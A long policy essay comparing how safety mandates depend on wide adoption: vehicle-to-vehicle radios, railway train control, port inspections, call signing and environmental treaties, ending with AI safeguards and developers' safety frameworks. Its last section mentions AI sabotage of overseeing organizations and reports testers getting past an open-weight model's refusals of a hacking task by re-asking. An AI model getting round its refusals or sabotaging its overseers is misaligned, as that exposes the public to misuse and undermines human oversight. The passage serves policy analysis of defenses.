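NHTSA's two payback dates, 2029 to 2032 for the whole program and 2024 to 2026 for the first cars to cover their own cost, come from the same forecast. The table gives the forecast's estimates in billions of dollars, with future amounts in the last two columns discounted at 3 percent a year.

| Year | Cost that year | Benefit that year | Running total since 2021 | Lifetime result for cars built that year |
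|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.2 to 2.9 | 0 | −2.8 to −2.2 | −2.9 to −2.2 |
| 2023 | 3.8 to 4.9 | 0.1 to 0.2 | −11.0 to −8.4 | −4.8 to −1.9 |
| 2024 | 3.7 to 5.0 | 0.5 to 0.6 | −15.1 to −11.2 | −4.0 to +1.8 |
| 2026 | 3.7 to 4.7 | 2.7 to 3.5 | −20.0 to −13.2 | +0.9 to +13.5 |
| 2027 | 3.6 to 4.7 | 4.8 to 6.3 | −19.9 to −11.0 | +6.1 to +21.8 |
| 2029 | 3.6 to 4.7 | 10.2 to 13.6 | −13.4 to +1.6 | +14.2 to +27.9 |
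| 2031 | 3.7 to 4.7 | 16.6 to 22.0 | +1.9 to +25.7 | +19.8 to +30.9 |

Under the least favorable assumptions, the radios in cars built in 2026 cost about $4.8 billion and prevent about $5.7 billion of losses over the cars' lifetimes, so they are worth building. Yet by the end of 2026, the program's total costs exceed its total benefits by $20 billion. NHTSA explained that the lifetime test leaves out the money spent on earlier cars. The program is also behind because buyers have already paid for all of that year's radios, but most of the crashes those radios will help prevent are still years away.

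Regulators deciding in 2017 whether to begin would need the running total, but by 2026 the money already spent can't be recovered, so a decision then about whether to continue should depend on the lifetime result for cars not yet built. The running total also measures how much the country could lose if the radios became useless partway through. On this schedule, that potential loss is greatest in about 2026, at $13 billion to $20 billion.

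### How the rule failed

In 1999 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which allocates US radio spectrum, reserved a 75-megahertz band for transport. The intended technology was dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), a relative of Wi-Fi. NHTSA based its 2014 notice and 2017 proposal on DSRC, and any alternative had to be compatible with it.

A rival called cellular V2X (C-V2X) then gained support among some carmakers and suppliers. It uses mobile-phone technology, but cars can exchange messages directly without a phone mast. According to the FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024), DSRC and C-V2X are not interoperable, so a car with one cannot use signals from a car with the other. Splitting cars between the two greatly reduces the benefit. If every car had a radio, half DSRC and half C-V2X, only 50 percent of encounters would involve a matching pair (0.5² + 0.5²).

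In November 2020 the FCC gave the lower 45 megahertz of the band to Wi-Fi and similar uses and told transport users to switch to C-V2X in the remaining 30. It reasoned that DSRC had not been widely deployed in 20 years, that drivers could get many of the promised safety features by other means, and that faster Wi-Fi would benefit the public more. The Intelligent Transportation Society of America and an association of state highway officials went to court to recover the 45 megahertz, and a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2022.

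NHTSA abandoned the rule the following year, concluding in the Federal Register (2023) that it could not reasonably revise the proposal to fit these changes. It still thought V2V held "tremendous promise".

The FCC took back most of the band partly because so few vehicles used it, and few did partly because NHTSA had not required the radios. NHTSA then withdrew its rule partly because the FCC had changed the band.

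### Spectrum, technology, cost or politics

The loss of spectrum, the official explanation, accounts well for the rule's withdrawal in 2023. About 20 automotive organizations had told NHTSA that it would need to revisit its proposal if the FCC changed the band. But NHTSA had planned to issue its final rule in 2019 and had not done so when the FCC acted in late 2020, so something else must have stalled the rule first.

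Politics is a plausible cause of that delay. NHTSA published the proposal on 12 January 2017, eight days before Donald Trump became president. By the end of the month, Trump had ordered agencies to repeal two rules for every new one and to offset the cost of new rules. A V2V mandate costing billions of dollars a year would have been very hard to fit under that order. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the order stopped the rule. NHTSA finally withdrew the proposal under the next president, whose administration favored V2V technology.

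Industry opposition is a weaker explanation. According to NHTSA's withdrawal notice, the proposal drew 492 comments, including more than 100 from organizations, most of which broadly supported a mandate. Most individual commenters worried about hacking, privacy or the health effects of radio waves. Carmakers that supported a mandate could still disagree about which radio it should require, and that disagreement grew after 2017.

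NHTSA's cost estimates left out a cost that contributed to the rule's failure, the value of the radio band to other users. The agency planned to add it in its final analysis. The FCC in effect weighed the competing uses itself and decided that most of the band was worth more to Wi-Fi. If NHTSA had counted this value from the start, it might have asked for a smaller band that was easier to defend.

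Of the explanations for the rule's failure, the one most likely to matter for any future rule is that radio technology changes faster than cars are replaced. Mobile networks move to a new generation about once a decade, while NHTSA expected the fleet to take almost 20 years to turn over. Engineers were already working on a 5G version of C-V2X when NHTSA withdrew the proposal. A new mandate would therefore need radios that later models can still communicate with, or radios that owners can replace cheaply.

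The failure would have been much more expensive a few years later. If NHTSA had kept to its schedule, carmakers would have sold about 36 million cars with DSRC radios by the end of 2023. This would have cost $9 billion to $11 billion and prevented less than $0.2 billion of crash losses.

### V2V in 2025 and 2026

The United States has no V2V mandate and is focusing on communication between vehicles and roadside equipment. The Department of Transportation plans nationwide vehicle-to-everything (V2X) radio by 2036, though Fierce Network's *Will nationwide V2X gain traction in the U.S.?* quotes a consultant who wonders whether carmakers will take part. RCR Wireless' *DoT releases national V2X plan* describes nearly $60 million in federal grants for Arizona, Texas and Wyoming. The largest project it details connects 750 roadside units, some of them virtual, with about 400 buses, emergency vehicles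 and trucks in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix.

The Maricopa project has so few vehicles that it can do almost nothing for encounters between cars, so its benefits come from intersections. A traffic signal that communicates with buses and ambulances is useful to the first vehicle with a radio, just as the FAA's ground stations made ADS-B Out useful to the first aircraft that transmitted. According to OmniTrust (2026), a security company working on the project, the system will also send messages over ordinary phone networks, so the county need not wait for a radio at every intersection. The company is selling the system, but its reasoning is sound, because a government that supplies one side of each encounter does not have to wait for a critical mass of equipped vehicles.

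Small trials of this kind have shown some benefits. Jalopnik's *The Technology That Promises To Make Smart Highways A Reality* reports that Cleveland bus drivers reacted 19 percent faster when the system warned them of pedestrians in certain crosswalks. The Tampa pilot recorded 9 percent fewer forward-collision conflicts. Because these trials tested particular warnings in particular places, they are limited evidence of how the technology would perform across a national fleet of private cars.

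Carmakers seem unlikely to adopt the technology widely on their own. Microwave Journal's *The Challenges and Opportunities with Implementing V2X* forecast that, without a mandate, only 16 percent of the vehicles produced in North America in 2030 would have V2X, well below the 25 percent NHTSA assumed for voluntary adoption. If 16 percent of all vehicles on the road eventually had it, fewer than 3 percent of encounters would be between two equipped vehicles.

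European governments have let both radio types use the band. Shivam's *V2X explained* describes a fragmented approach that relies mostly on DSRC and on C-ROADS, a large cross-border program of roadside equipment. Volkswagen began fitting a DSRC-type radio as standard on the Golf in late 2019, without a mandate. This is only a partial exception to NHTSA's view that no carmaker would go first, because Volkswagen sells so many cars in Europe that its own customers meet each other fairly often. Europe has more cars with V2V than if its governments had waited for one standard, but it risks having two groups of cars that cannot warn each other.

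China chose C-V2X early. It reserved spectrum for the technology in 2018, and in 2024 it selected 20 cities for trials that connect cars with roadside equipment and shared computing. Choosing one radio technology nationwide avoids the split between technologies in Europe. Roadside equipment also helps early buyers of radios, but it does not make other drivers buy them.

India is choosing the radio technology its vehicles will use to communicate. Financial Express' *TRAI moves to enable connected mobility with V2X framework* reports that the telecoms department has backed C-V2X in principle and proposed 30 megahertz for it, with another 20 in reserve. The regulator was still consulting on the rules in mid-2026. By starting late, India loses years of possible benefit, but it will have much less obsolete equipment to replace because it has few radios installed so far.

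### Positive train control

In September 2008 a commuter train in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The following month Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act, which required positive train control (PTC) by the end of 2015 on many main lines, including those with regular passenger services and those carrying poisonous gases.

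PTC connects a computer in the locomotive, radio units beside the track and servers in the railroad's offices. The version that the large freight railroads chose works roughly like this:

1. The office sends the locomotive details of the track ahead, including speed limits and how far the train may go.
2. The locomotive computer uses satellite signals to find the train's position.
3. Units beside the track report the state of signals and switches by radio.
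4. If the train is about to break a limit, the computer alerts the crew.
5. If the crew does not act, the system slows or stops the train.

Positive train control can prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, entry into work zones and movement through wrongly set switches. It does not protect people walking on the track or drivers at road crossings.

PTC protects a train only when both the locomotive and the track have it. If half of locomotives and half of track had it and railroads matched them at random, only a quarter of journeys would have protection, as with V2V. But a railroad can send its equipped locomotives to its equipped lines, which lets it protect its trains from its own crews' mistakes without waiting for other companies.

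American railroads often run trains on each other's track, so a train without PTC can pass a red signal and hit one that has it. Congress therefore required interoperability, meaning that a visiting railroad's locomotives must communicate with the track owner's system and keep doing so as they cross between companies' tracks. This requirement made each railroad's progress depend on its neighbors.

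### The missed deadline and the extensions

Warnings that railroads might miss the deadline came early. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, urged the railroad regulator to analyze whether the industry would meet the deadline and report to Congress (GAO 2010). In 2013 GAO's *Positive Train Control* found that only one of the four major freight railroads it examined expected to finish on time. In August 2015 the Federal Railroad Administration told Congress in its *Positive Train Control Status Report* (2015) that most railroads would be late. According to PBS NewsHour, the regulator's figures showed that Union Pacific, the country's largest freight railroad, had equipped none of its 6,532 locomotives.

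A month later, GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) reported that 20 of the 29 railroads GAO interviewed expected to be one to five years late, and another three could give no date. The delays came mostly from technical and supply problems, not unwillingness. Congress had set the deadline before suppliers had designed or tested the parts to work together, and a full system needed more than 20 major components. Only two companies made the office servers and two made the locomotive computers. Some smaller railroads had trouble finding a supplier, and one commuter railroad reported that some costs had tripled.

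The need to work with other railroads caused further delays. One large freight railroad had 260 tenants (companies that use its track) and had to decide which of them needed PTC. Five railroads expected to finish equipping their own track and trains on time, and four of them were not using the system that the large freight railroads had developed jointly. Their simpler arrangements let them finish earlier, but they still depended on neighboring railroads that were behind schedule.

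The FCC also delayed the work. In 2013 it asked freight railroads to stop building radio poles because they had put up about 10,000 without its required review of effects on the environment and on sites important to Native American tribes. The railroads told GAO they lost at least a year. A regulator setting a lead time has to include the time other agencies will need, and the railroad regulator had not foreseen the FCC's review.

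In May 2015, an Amtrak train going too fast derailed in Philadelphia, killing eight people. PTC was not yet operating on that section of track, and the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that it would have prevented the accident. Delay had therefore led to deaths even before the deadline passed.

The deadline would have been difficult to enforce because most of the industry was about to miss it. The regulator could fine a railroad up to $25,000 for a willful failure to finish a section of track, a small sum for a company spending billions. The railroads had a stronger threat, since some warned that they might stop service without an extension, as Urgent Communications' *Positive-train-control (PTC) requirements still undecided as end-of-year deadline looms* reported in 2015.

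Of the 29 railroads GAO interviewed, 27 wanted more time, but they disagreed on how to grant it. Fourteen preferred one new date for everyone, partly because different dates would make it harder for host and tenant railroads to coordinate. Some also feared that a railroad that finished first would suffer if early problems with the system slowed its trains while competitors ran normally. Nine preferred individual extensions, which would reflect each company's difficulties and protect those that had simply started late less. GAO had recommended individual extensions in 2013 to avoid another blanket deadline that might fail in the same way.

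In October 2015 Congress combined the two. It moved the general deadline to the end of 2018 and let the regulator give up to two more years to railroads that had met conditions such as installing their hardware and securing radio spectrum. These conditions were good because a railroad had to do more than ask for extra time, though they still rewarded installation more than working service. At the end of 2019, GAO found that more than three quarters of the 42 railroads then covered were in advanced testing or had PTC running on their own track, but they still had work to do.

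The last stage depended heavily on making different railroads' systems work together. New York's Long Island Rail Road achieved full interoperability with Amtrak on 5 December 2020, according to the MTA, its parent agency. On 29 December the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that 41 railroads were operating PTC on all 57,536 required route miles, and that the railroads had reported interoperability between every host and tenant railroad that needed it.

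In its 2015 audit, GAO had put the requirement at about 68,000 miles. Railroads could ask the regulator to excuse lines that no longer carried poisonous gases, and several did, which probably explains some of the difference. A mandate can reach 100 percent compliance partly because it comes to cover less, although moving dangerous cargo off a line also reduces the risk there.

Federal grants and loans for PTC came to about $3.4 billion. Industry groups put the cost at more than $9 billion for the largest freight railroads and more than $3.5 billion for commuter railroads. The federal money mattered most to commuter and small railroads. One small company faced a bill of $32 million, equal to ten years of its capital projects, and some commuter railroads thought bridge repairs were more urgent. The large freight companies did not list funding as a problem. A subsidy does more good here if the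 government directs it to those whose delay would hold up others.

PTC survived delays that would probably have ended the V2V rule. Congress had required PTC by law, so the regulator could not withdraw the requirement, which applied to 41 companies that the regulator could identify. The largest freight railroads had also formed a company to buy radio spectrum, some of which it leased to others, while V2V relied on a band that the FCC had reserved at no charge and could reassign. And a railroad that installed PTC protected its own trains even before neighboring railroads had installed it.

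### Signs that a phase-in is failing

Repeated extensions are the most visible sign of trouble, but they can mislead. Railroads got two extensions and still finished. Between 2011 and the end of 2014, the number of freight locomotives with at least some positive train control equipment rose from 2,623 to 13,110, and the number of trackside units rose from 3,284 to 19,245. Growth like that suggests more time will help. A party that can give no completion date is a worse sign than one that expects to be five years late. A regulator needs detailed reports from each party to tell the difference, but in 2015 GAO found that the railroads' annual reports did not give enough information.

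Unsettled standards are harder to fix by allowing more time. Less than a year before the 2015 deadline, the railroad industry had finished only 27 of its 34 interoperability standards, and the server software that most railroads needed was still in testing that summer. Some companies installed hardware before the software was ready. One small railroad found thousands of defects when it tested its system. Before the phase-in period begins, a regulator can ask for a field test in which equipment from competing suppliers exchanges messages reliably. DSRC and C-V2X equipment would have failed that test because the two can't exchange messages with each other.

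The clearest sign of failure is equipment that people bought and then switched off, which counts of installed units don't show. GAO avoided this problem with PTC by counting a railroad as finished only when it had a certified system running on all its required track and working with the other railroads there. For V2V, DSRC units may operate until 14 December 2026, after which the FCC will end their authorization and delete them from its license records. Utah's transport department told the FCC that it would replace the DSRC radios in its vehicles with C-V2X, and asked for compensation. The FCC refused to make anyone reimburse the owners, so agencies that adopted early have to pay for a second set of radios or do without. This gives other agencies a good reason to wait for someone else to adopt first next time.

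## Reaching parties the rule does not bind

The 41 railroads that had to install positive train control all ran trains in the United States, so one regulator could count, inspect and fine them. But ships and phone calls cross borders, and American officials can't order a Greek shipowner or a Pakistani phone company to install anything, even though the ship may meet American ships at sea and the company's calls may reach American phones. A government can instead refuse entry to foreigners who lack the required equipment, or make domestic companies answer for the foreigners they deal with. It can also join other governments in writing a treaty that takes effect only once enough states have joined, or in restricting trade with states that stay out.

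### Refusing entry: port inspections

International conventions set minimum standards for ships, and each country must enforce them on the ships it registers. But owners choose where to register, and some registries check very little. Ports therefore also inspect visiting foreign ships, checking them against the international rules on safety, pollution, and crews' living and working conditions, according to Shipping Telegraph's *Ship detention rate for 2024 rises on European port state control body*. A port doesn't need the consent of the country of registration because the ship has entered its territory, much as the FAA can keep aircraft without transponders out of busy airspace. The main conventions also tell ports to treat ships from non-member states no more favorably than others, so a country can't exempt its fleet by refusing to sign.

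If inspectors find a serious defect, they detain the ship until the owner fixes it, and a detained ship earns nothing. European countries and Canada pool their inspection results under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU). The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) sorts countries of registration into white, grey and black lists by their ships' records, and inspectors board high-risk ships more often. Under European Union rules dating from 2009, a ship registered in a grey- or black-listed country could be banned from the region's ports after a third detention within two or three years, with a first ban lasting at least three months.

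Pooling matters because a single strict port would mostly lose business. If Rotterdam alone turned away unsafe ships, they could unload in Antwerp, and their owners would have no reason to repair them. Owners lose much more when every port in the region bans their ships.

In 2025, Paris MoU inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections, found deficiencies in 9,879 of them (60 percent), detained 688 ships and banned 19, according to IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern in Paris MoU* (2026). The detention rate was 4.18 percent, up from 4.03 percent in 2024 (Paris MoU, 2026) and 3.15 percent in 2018 (Maritime Professional, *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published*, 2019). The rate alone doesn't show whether ships have got worse or inspectors have got better at choosing which ones to board.

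The detention rate in the Asia-Pacific region has been falling. Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* reports a record 35,546 inspections. World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* credits the inspections with driving out substandard ships, because the accident rate has fallen and correlates strongly with the detention rate. This suggests that inspections help, but newer ships or better navigation equipment could also lower both rates, and lenient inspectors would lower detentions.

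Owners can evade inspection with forged papers, since inspectors look at a ship's certificates first. In May 2026, the Paris MoU's committee discussed a growing number of ships with fraudulent registrations and certificates, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026). Owners can also avoid ports with strict inspections. A tanker that carries sanctioned oil between two tolerant ports still shares sea lanes with ships that are strictly inspected.

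How much protection is lost when a few ships never visit a strict port depends on the equipment. Large ships on international voyages must carry the Automatic Identification System, a radio that broadcasts their position and picks up other ships' broadcasts, as ADS-B does for aircraft. Its protection falls only slightly if a few ships go without it, but the same gap could remove all the protection of a weakest-link measure.

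### Duties on the gateway: signing phone calls

Phone calls connect in seconds, so regulators can't hold them the way they can hold a ship in port. The United States therefore puts most of the burden on American phone companies, including those that bring in calls from abroad.

Robocallers often fake the number that appears on the screen, so that a call from a fraudster seems to come from a bank or a neighbor. The American defense is a set of technical standards called STIR/SHAKEN, which the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) explains. It works like this:

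1. The carrier that puts the call on the network attaches a digital signature, which includes the calling number and a grade. An A means that the carrier knows the customer and the customer's right to use the number. A B means that it knows only the customer, and a C that it can vouch for neither.
2. The signature travels with the call through any carriers in the middle.
3. The carrier at the receiving end checks the signature and can use it in deciding whether to label or block the call.

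A call loses its signature if any carrier on its path uses an older switched line instead of internet technology. If four carriers handle a call and each has an 80 percent chance of preserving the signature, 41 percent of calls arrive signed (0.8⁴). For 90 percent to arrive signed, each carrier's chance would have to be about 97 percent.

Congress passed the signing law in December 2019, and the duties arrived in stages.

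| In force from | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2021 | Larger carriers | Sign and check calls on the internet-based parts of their networks |
| 30 June 2022 | Small carriers without lines of their own | The same |
| 11 April 2023 | US carriers receiving calls from abroad | Take calls showing US numbers only from foreign carriers listed in an FCC database |
| 30 June 2023 | Small carriers with their own lines, and carriers that bring in foreign calls | Sign calls |
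| 31 December 2023 | The first middle carrier to receive an unsigned call | Sign it |

The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025) noted that only two hardship extensions remained by the end of 2025. One covers carriers that can't get signing credentials, and the other covers small satellite carriers. Older switched networks have a separate, open-ended exemption.

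**Foreign calls.** The FCC can't make foreign carriers sign calls. Instead, according to its *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), a foreign carrier that sends calls showing US numbers directly to an American carrier must file a plan for preventing illegal calls and promise to help trace suspicious ones within 24 hours. If the FCC removes it from the database, American carriers must refuse those calls. The FCC argues that this is lawful because it regulates only American companies and affects foreigners indirectly. The American company that brings the call into the country, known as a gateway provider, must sign it if it arrives unsigned. Since the gateway doesn't know the caller, its signature shows little more than where the call entered the country.

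The threat works because a foreign carrier has a lot to lose if it can't reach American phones. A small country that copied the rule might find that foreign carriers ignored the paperwork and dropped the route. The American rule covers only calls that show US numbers, so a caller can avoid it by showing a foreign number. In May 2026 the FCC proposed that gateways' programs against illegal calls cover every call they carry.

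More than four years after the first deadline, most calls still arrived without a signature. The FCC relies on figures from TransNexus, a company that sells call-signing software, which show that the share of calls arriving signed fell from 49 percent in October 2024 to 38 percent in September 2025. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from January 2026* (2026) shows a recovery to 44.9 percent, and its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* (2026) shows a slight fall.

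TransNexus blames older switched lines for unsigned calls. TNS (2026), which analyzes calls for carriers, found that 85 percent of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2025, but only 17.5 percent of traffic between smaller ones. It similarly attributes the difference to small carriers' slow move to internet technology.

So many honest calls lose their signatures that a missing signature is weak evidence of fraud. A carrier that blocked every unsigned call in January 2026 would have blocked more than half of all calls. Robocallers benefit because they can choose routes that remove signatures, which honest callers use only by accident. Banking and debt-collection groups told the FCC that scammers deliberately send calls over older lines to remove the signatures. If that is common, caller authentication is close to a weakest-link measure, and the share of signed calls overstates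 the protection.

Carriers can close the gap by replacing the older lines or by using another method to deliver the signature. AT&T aims to shut down most of its copper network by the end of 2029, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Adopts Copper Retirement, Call Center Onshoring Orders* (2026), and the FCC made such closures easier in March 2026. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025) proposed requiring carriers to either upgrade or adopt another delivery method. In one such method, the first carrier posts the signature to an internet server and a later carrier fetches it. Another sends the information over the old line itself but requires an agreement between each pair of neighboring carriers.

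Law360's *Rural Telecom Providers Worried Over IP Transition Costs* reports that rural carriers support the move to internet technology but object to paying a disproportionate share while larger carriers get the benefits. Their objection is reasonable, because a rural carrier's upgrade also protects other companies' customers. A subsidy would address this network externality better than another deadline.

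The FCC's May 2026 proposal would also forbid carriers to route calls over older lines to strip their signatures, and require them to block unsigned calls that arrive over the internet. The blocking rule is sensible because there is almost no innocent reason for a domestic call carried entirely over the internet to be unsigned. But the FCC asked whether this rule would push dishonest carriers to connect only through older lines, so the two rules probably have to be adopted together.

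**Signatures from dishonest carriers.** Even if every call were signed, callers could still be dishonest. TransUnion, the credit bureau, told the FCC that 89.4 percent of calls from the ten companies TransNexus considered the biggest sources of robocalls carried an A grade. The signature shows which carrier vouched for the call, and some carriers will vouch for anyone who pays. Foreign carriers also pass as domestic by using a rented server or a shared address in the United States. The FCC proposes to counter this by classifying carriers by where they incorporated.

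The number of offenders seems manageable. ZipDX, a conferencing company that tracks robocalls, attributed 80 percent of the illegal calls it analyzed to 25 carriers. Expelling a few dozen companies may therefore be more useful than getting the last thousand to sign. Phillips (2026) reports in *Fed up with robocalls?* that the FCC voted on 19 November 2026 to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers. Still, an expelled owner can return under a new company name, and carriers earn money from the traffic they are supposed to refuse. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Weighs Efforts to Address Robocalls as Industry Pushes Back* (2026) concludes that the measures have reduced some faking of numbers but have not stopped scam calls, particularly from overseas.

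### Treaties that wait for enough members: ballast water

Ships take on water in one port for stability and pump it out in another, along with whatever was living in it. Zebra mussels probably reached the North American Great Lakes this way in the 1980s. One ship can introduce a species, so a country can't protect its coast by cleaning up only its own fleet.

In February 2004 the members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency, adopted a convention requiring ships to manage their ballast water and eventually treat it. The convention would take effect twelve months after at least 30 states with a combined total of at least 35 percent of the world's merchant tonnage had joined.

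This kind of threshold reassures early joiners. A treatment system can cost more than a million dollars per ship, and a state that imposed it alone would drive owners to other registries. With the threshold, a state that joins has no obligations until a third of the world's fleet is covered. Early joiners can still lose if the threshold is lower than the critical mass.

The convention met the state requirement fairly early, with more than 30 members by 2012, but those states had only about a quarter of the tonnage. Panama, with about 18 percent of the world's tonnage, had not joined. Without it, reaching the required 35 percent took 43 percent of the remaining tonnage. Panama had no reason to hurry, though by joining it could have brought the treaty into force years earlier.

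Finland's small fleet brought the total to 35.14 percent in September 2016, and the convention took effect in September 2017, 13 years and 7 months after its adoption. Panama joined about a month after Finland. By then its ships were going to face the rules in members' ports whether or not it joined, because the convention's equal-treatment clause covers non-members' ships.

Because of the delay, the convention missed its original schedule, under which existing ships would have been treating their ballast water by about 2016. In 2017 the members gave some of those ships until September 2024. The threshold was not the only cause of the delay. Shipowners also doubted that the early treatment systems worked, and the US Coast Guard did not approve one until December 2016. The United States never joined the convention and applies its own rules to ships that discharge in its waters, which is another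 case of refusing entry.

A high threshold also gives the last large holdout bargaining power. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases could take effect only after ratification by industrialized countries that together produced at least 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Once the United States, which produced 36 percent, had refused to ratify, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which produced 17 percent. It took effect in February 2005, soon after Russia ratified it and more than seven years after its adoption.

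### Trade limits on non-members: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. It too had a threshold, and could take effect only after at least 11 states with two thirds of world consumption had joined. Governments signed it in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. Every UN member state had joined by 2009.

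Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed not to trade the ozone-depleting chemicals it limited with states that stayed out. They banned imports from non-members in 1990 and exports to them from 1993, and later restricted trade in products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member that could show it was meeting the limits was exempt from the ban.

The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these limits changed the kind of problem the governments faced. An invented example with 100 identical countries shows the problem without the limits. Each country that phases out the chemicals loses 10 points and gives every country, including itself, 0.2 points. If all 100 take part, each ends up 10 points ahead (20 − 10). But a country gains only 0.2 points from its own phase-out, so it does better by staying out, however many others join.

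Now suppose that members and outsiders cannot trade with each other, and that trade with each partner is worth 0.3 points. If 66 other countries have joined, a new member trades with those 66 instead of the 33 outsiders. The 33 extra partners are worth 9.9 points, slightly more than the 9.8-point net cost of joining. Each further member makes joining more attractive, so the rest follow, as they do after a tipping set has moved. Before that point, joining leaves a country worse off. If only ten countries had joined, each would have given up trade with 90 others. Barrett's solution is to start the trade limits only once participation reaches a minimum level.

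The threat also has to be believable. Trade bans usually hurt the countries that impose them, which tempts members to let them lapse. But Barrett points out that without this ban, factories could have moved to non-members and shipped the same chemicals back. Enforcing it therefore protected members' own manufacturers as well as the ozone layer. Because other governments expected enforcement, members seldom had to carry out the threat.

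It is hard to say how much of the success came from the trade limits. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that controls would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if no other country acted, so acting alone was worthwhile for the largest consumer. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after members agreed to a fund to help poorer countries pay. Barrett's argument best explains why countries with less to gain from their own cuts also joined, and why none has left since.

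Trade limits fail if the trade is worth too little. If trade with each partner in the example were worth 0.09 points instead of 0.3, a lone holdout facing 99 members would lose 8.9 points and save 9.8, so it would stay out. A country with a large home market is in roughly this position, since it can make and sell the product without exporting.

The target may also retaliate. In 2012 the European Union began charging foreign airlines for carbon emissions on flights to and from Europe. China forbade its airlines to take part, and Airbus complained that Beijing was holding up orders for its aircraft. That November the EU suspended the charge for most flights to and from other continents, despite the size of its market.

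Evasion was a problem even for the Montreal Protocol. Smugglers brought CFCs into the United States in the 1990s, and in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. A later study traced much of the increase to eastern China. China had been a party to the treaty for two decades, so a ban on trade with non-members could not stop these emissions. They fell again after researchers published the evidence and the Chinese authorities acted.

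The ozone layer could survive that episode because damage to it adds up gradually, and a holdout with 1 percent of emissions undoes roughly 1 percent of the benefit. With a weakest-link measure, a single holdout can leave everyone else unprotected. Trade pressure is strongest on the last holdout, which has the most partners to lose, but a government willing to accept that loss can still refuse to adopt the measure.

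## Which AI safety measures depend on other developers

Frontier developers test and monitor their models, guard them against theft, and try to stop customers from using them for weapons or cyberattacks. Some of these measures lose more of their benefit than others when a developer doesn't adopt them. The four patterns from the first section fit them with one adjustment. A seat belt protects its buyer, but an AI safeguard mostly protects people outside the company, so the useful comparison is how much the public gains if only one developer adopts a measure.

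A model's *weights* are the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter it. With a closed model, customers send requests to the developer's computers, and the developer can refuse a request.

| Measure | Closest pattern | What the public gains if one developer acts alone |
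|---|---|---|
| Testing and monitoring its own models | Own-benefit | Fewer accidents caused by that developer's systems |
| Blocking misuse for weapons or cyberattacks | Weakest-link, with a delay | Time, until an unguarded model of the same ability appears |
| Pausing development | Weakest-link, with a delay | Time, up to the developer's lead over its nearest rival |
| Protecting weights from theft | Weakest-link, but cheaper if others adopt, a little like vaccination | Time, until a similar model is free to download or easier to steal |
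| Sharing incident reports | Cooperative, with every reader already able to receive | Lessons for all other developers from the first report |
| Marking AI-generated content | Cooperative, and weakest-link against deliberate forgers | A way to recognize that developer's output, but little evidence about unmarked content |

### What Google and Anthropic say

Developers publish *safety frameworks*, policies that set out which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the safety of frontier models as "a global public good" and states that some measures would reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

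Google applies this idea mainly to protecting model weights. It recommends a minimum security level for each dangerous capability, on a scale devised by the research organization RAND, and says the recommendations are of limited use to society unless the whole field follows them. For a model that could do the work of any of Google's own AI research teams, it recommends level 4, which would be expensive enough to slow research. Google stresses that the whole field has to adopt that level.

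Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table that separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. In shortened form, it looks like this:

| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep at least its present protections, such as filters on dangerous requests | Argue strongly that neither customers nor thieves become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
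| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, probably with level 4 security |
| Sabotage the organizations that rely on it | Report on its models' behavior and its monitoring of them | Argue strongly that sabotage will not make a later catastrophe much more likely |
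| Automate or greatly speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, and test its models' behavior | Argue strongly that state-backed attackers, insiders and the AI itself will not cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard in the first and third rows but doesn't guarantee it. It makes no such prediction for the second row, and for the fourth it says it cannot guarantee the safety of such advanced AI on its own. Preventing sabotage by its own models depends largely on its own precautions, while keeping out a foreign intelligence service may be beyond any company's ability.

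The standard in the first row covers only harm that people do through a developer's own products or with its stolen weights. Anthropic could meet it in full while an amateur got help from another developer's open-weight model to do the same harm.

### Are misuse safeguards a weakest-link measure?

If the best AI model refuses to help a criminal find a way into a hospital's network, the criminal can try another. Open-weight models are the obvious alternatives, because monitoring, filters and account bans all require control over who uses a model, and a developer permanently gives up that control when it publishes the weights.

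Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times. An attempt at a long simulated attack with DeepSeek cost about $1.19 at advertised prices, against $85 for the closed models AISI used for comparison.

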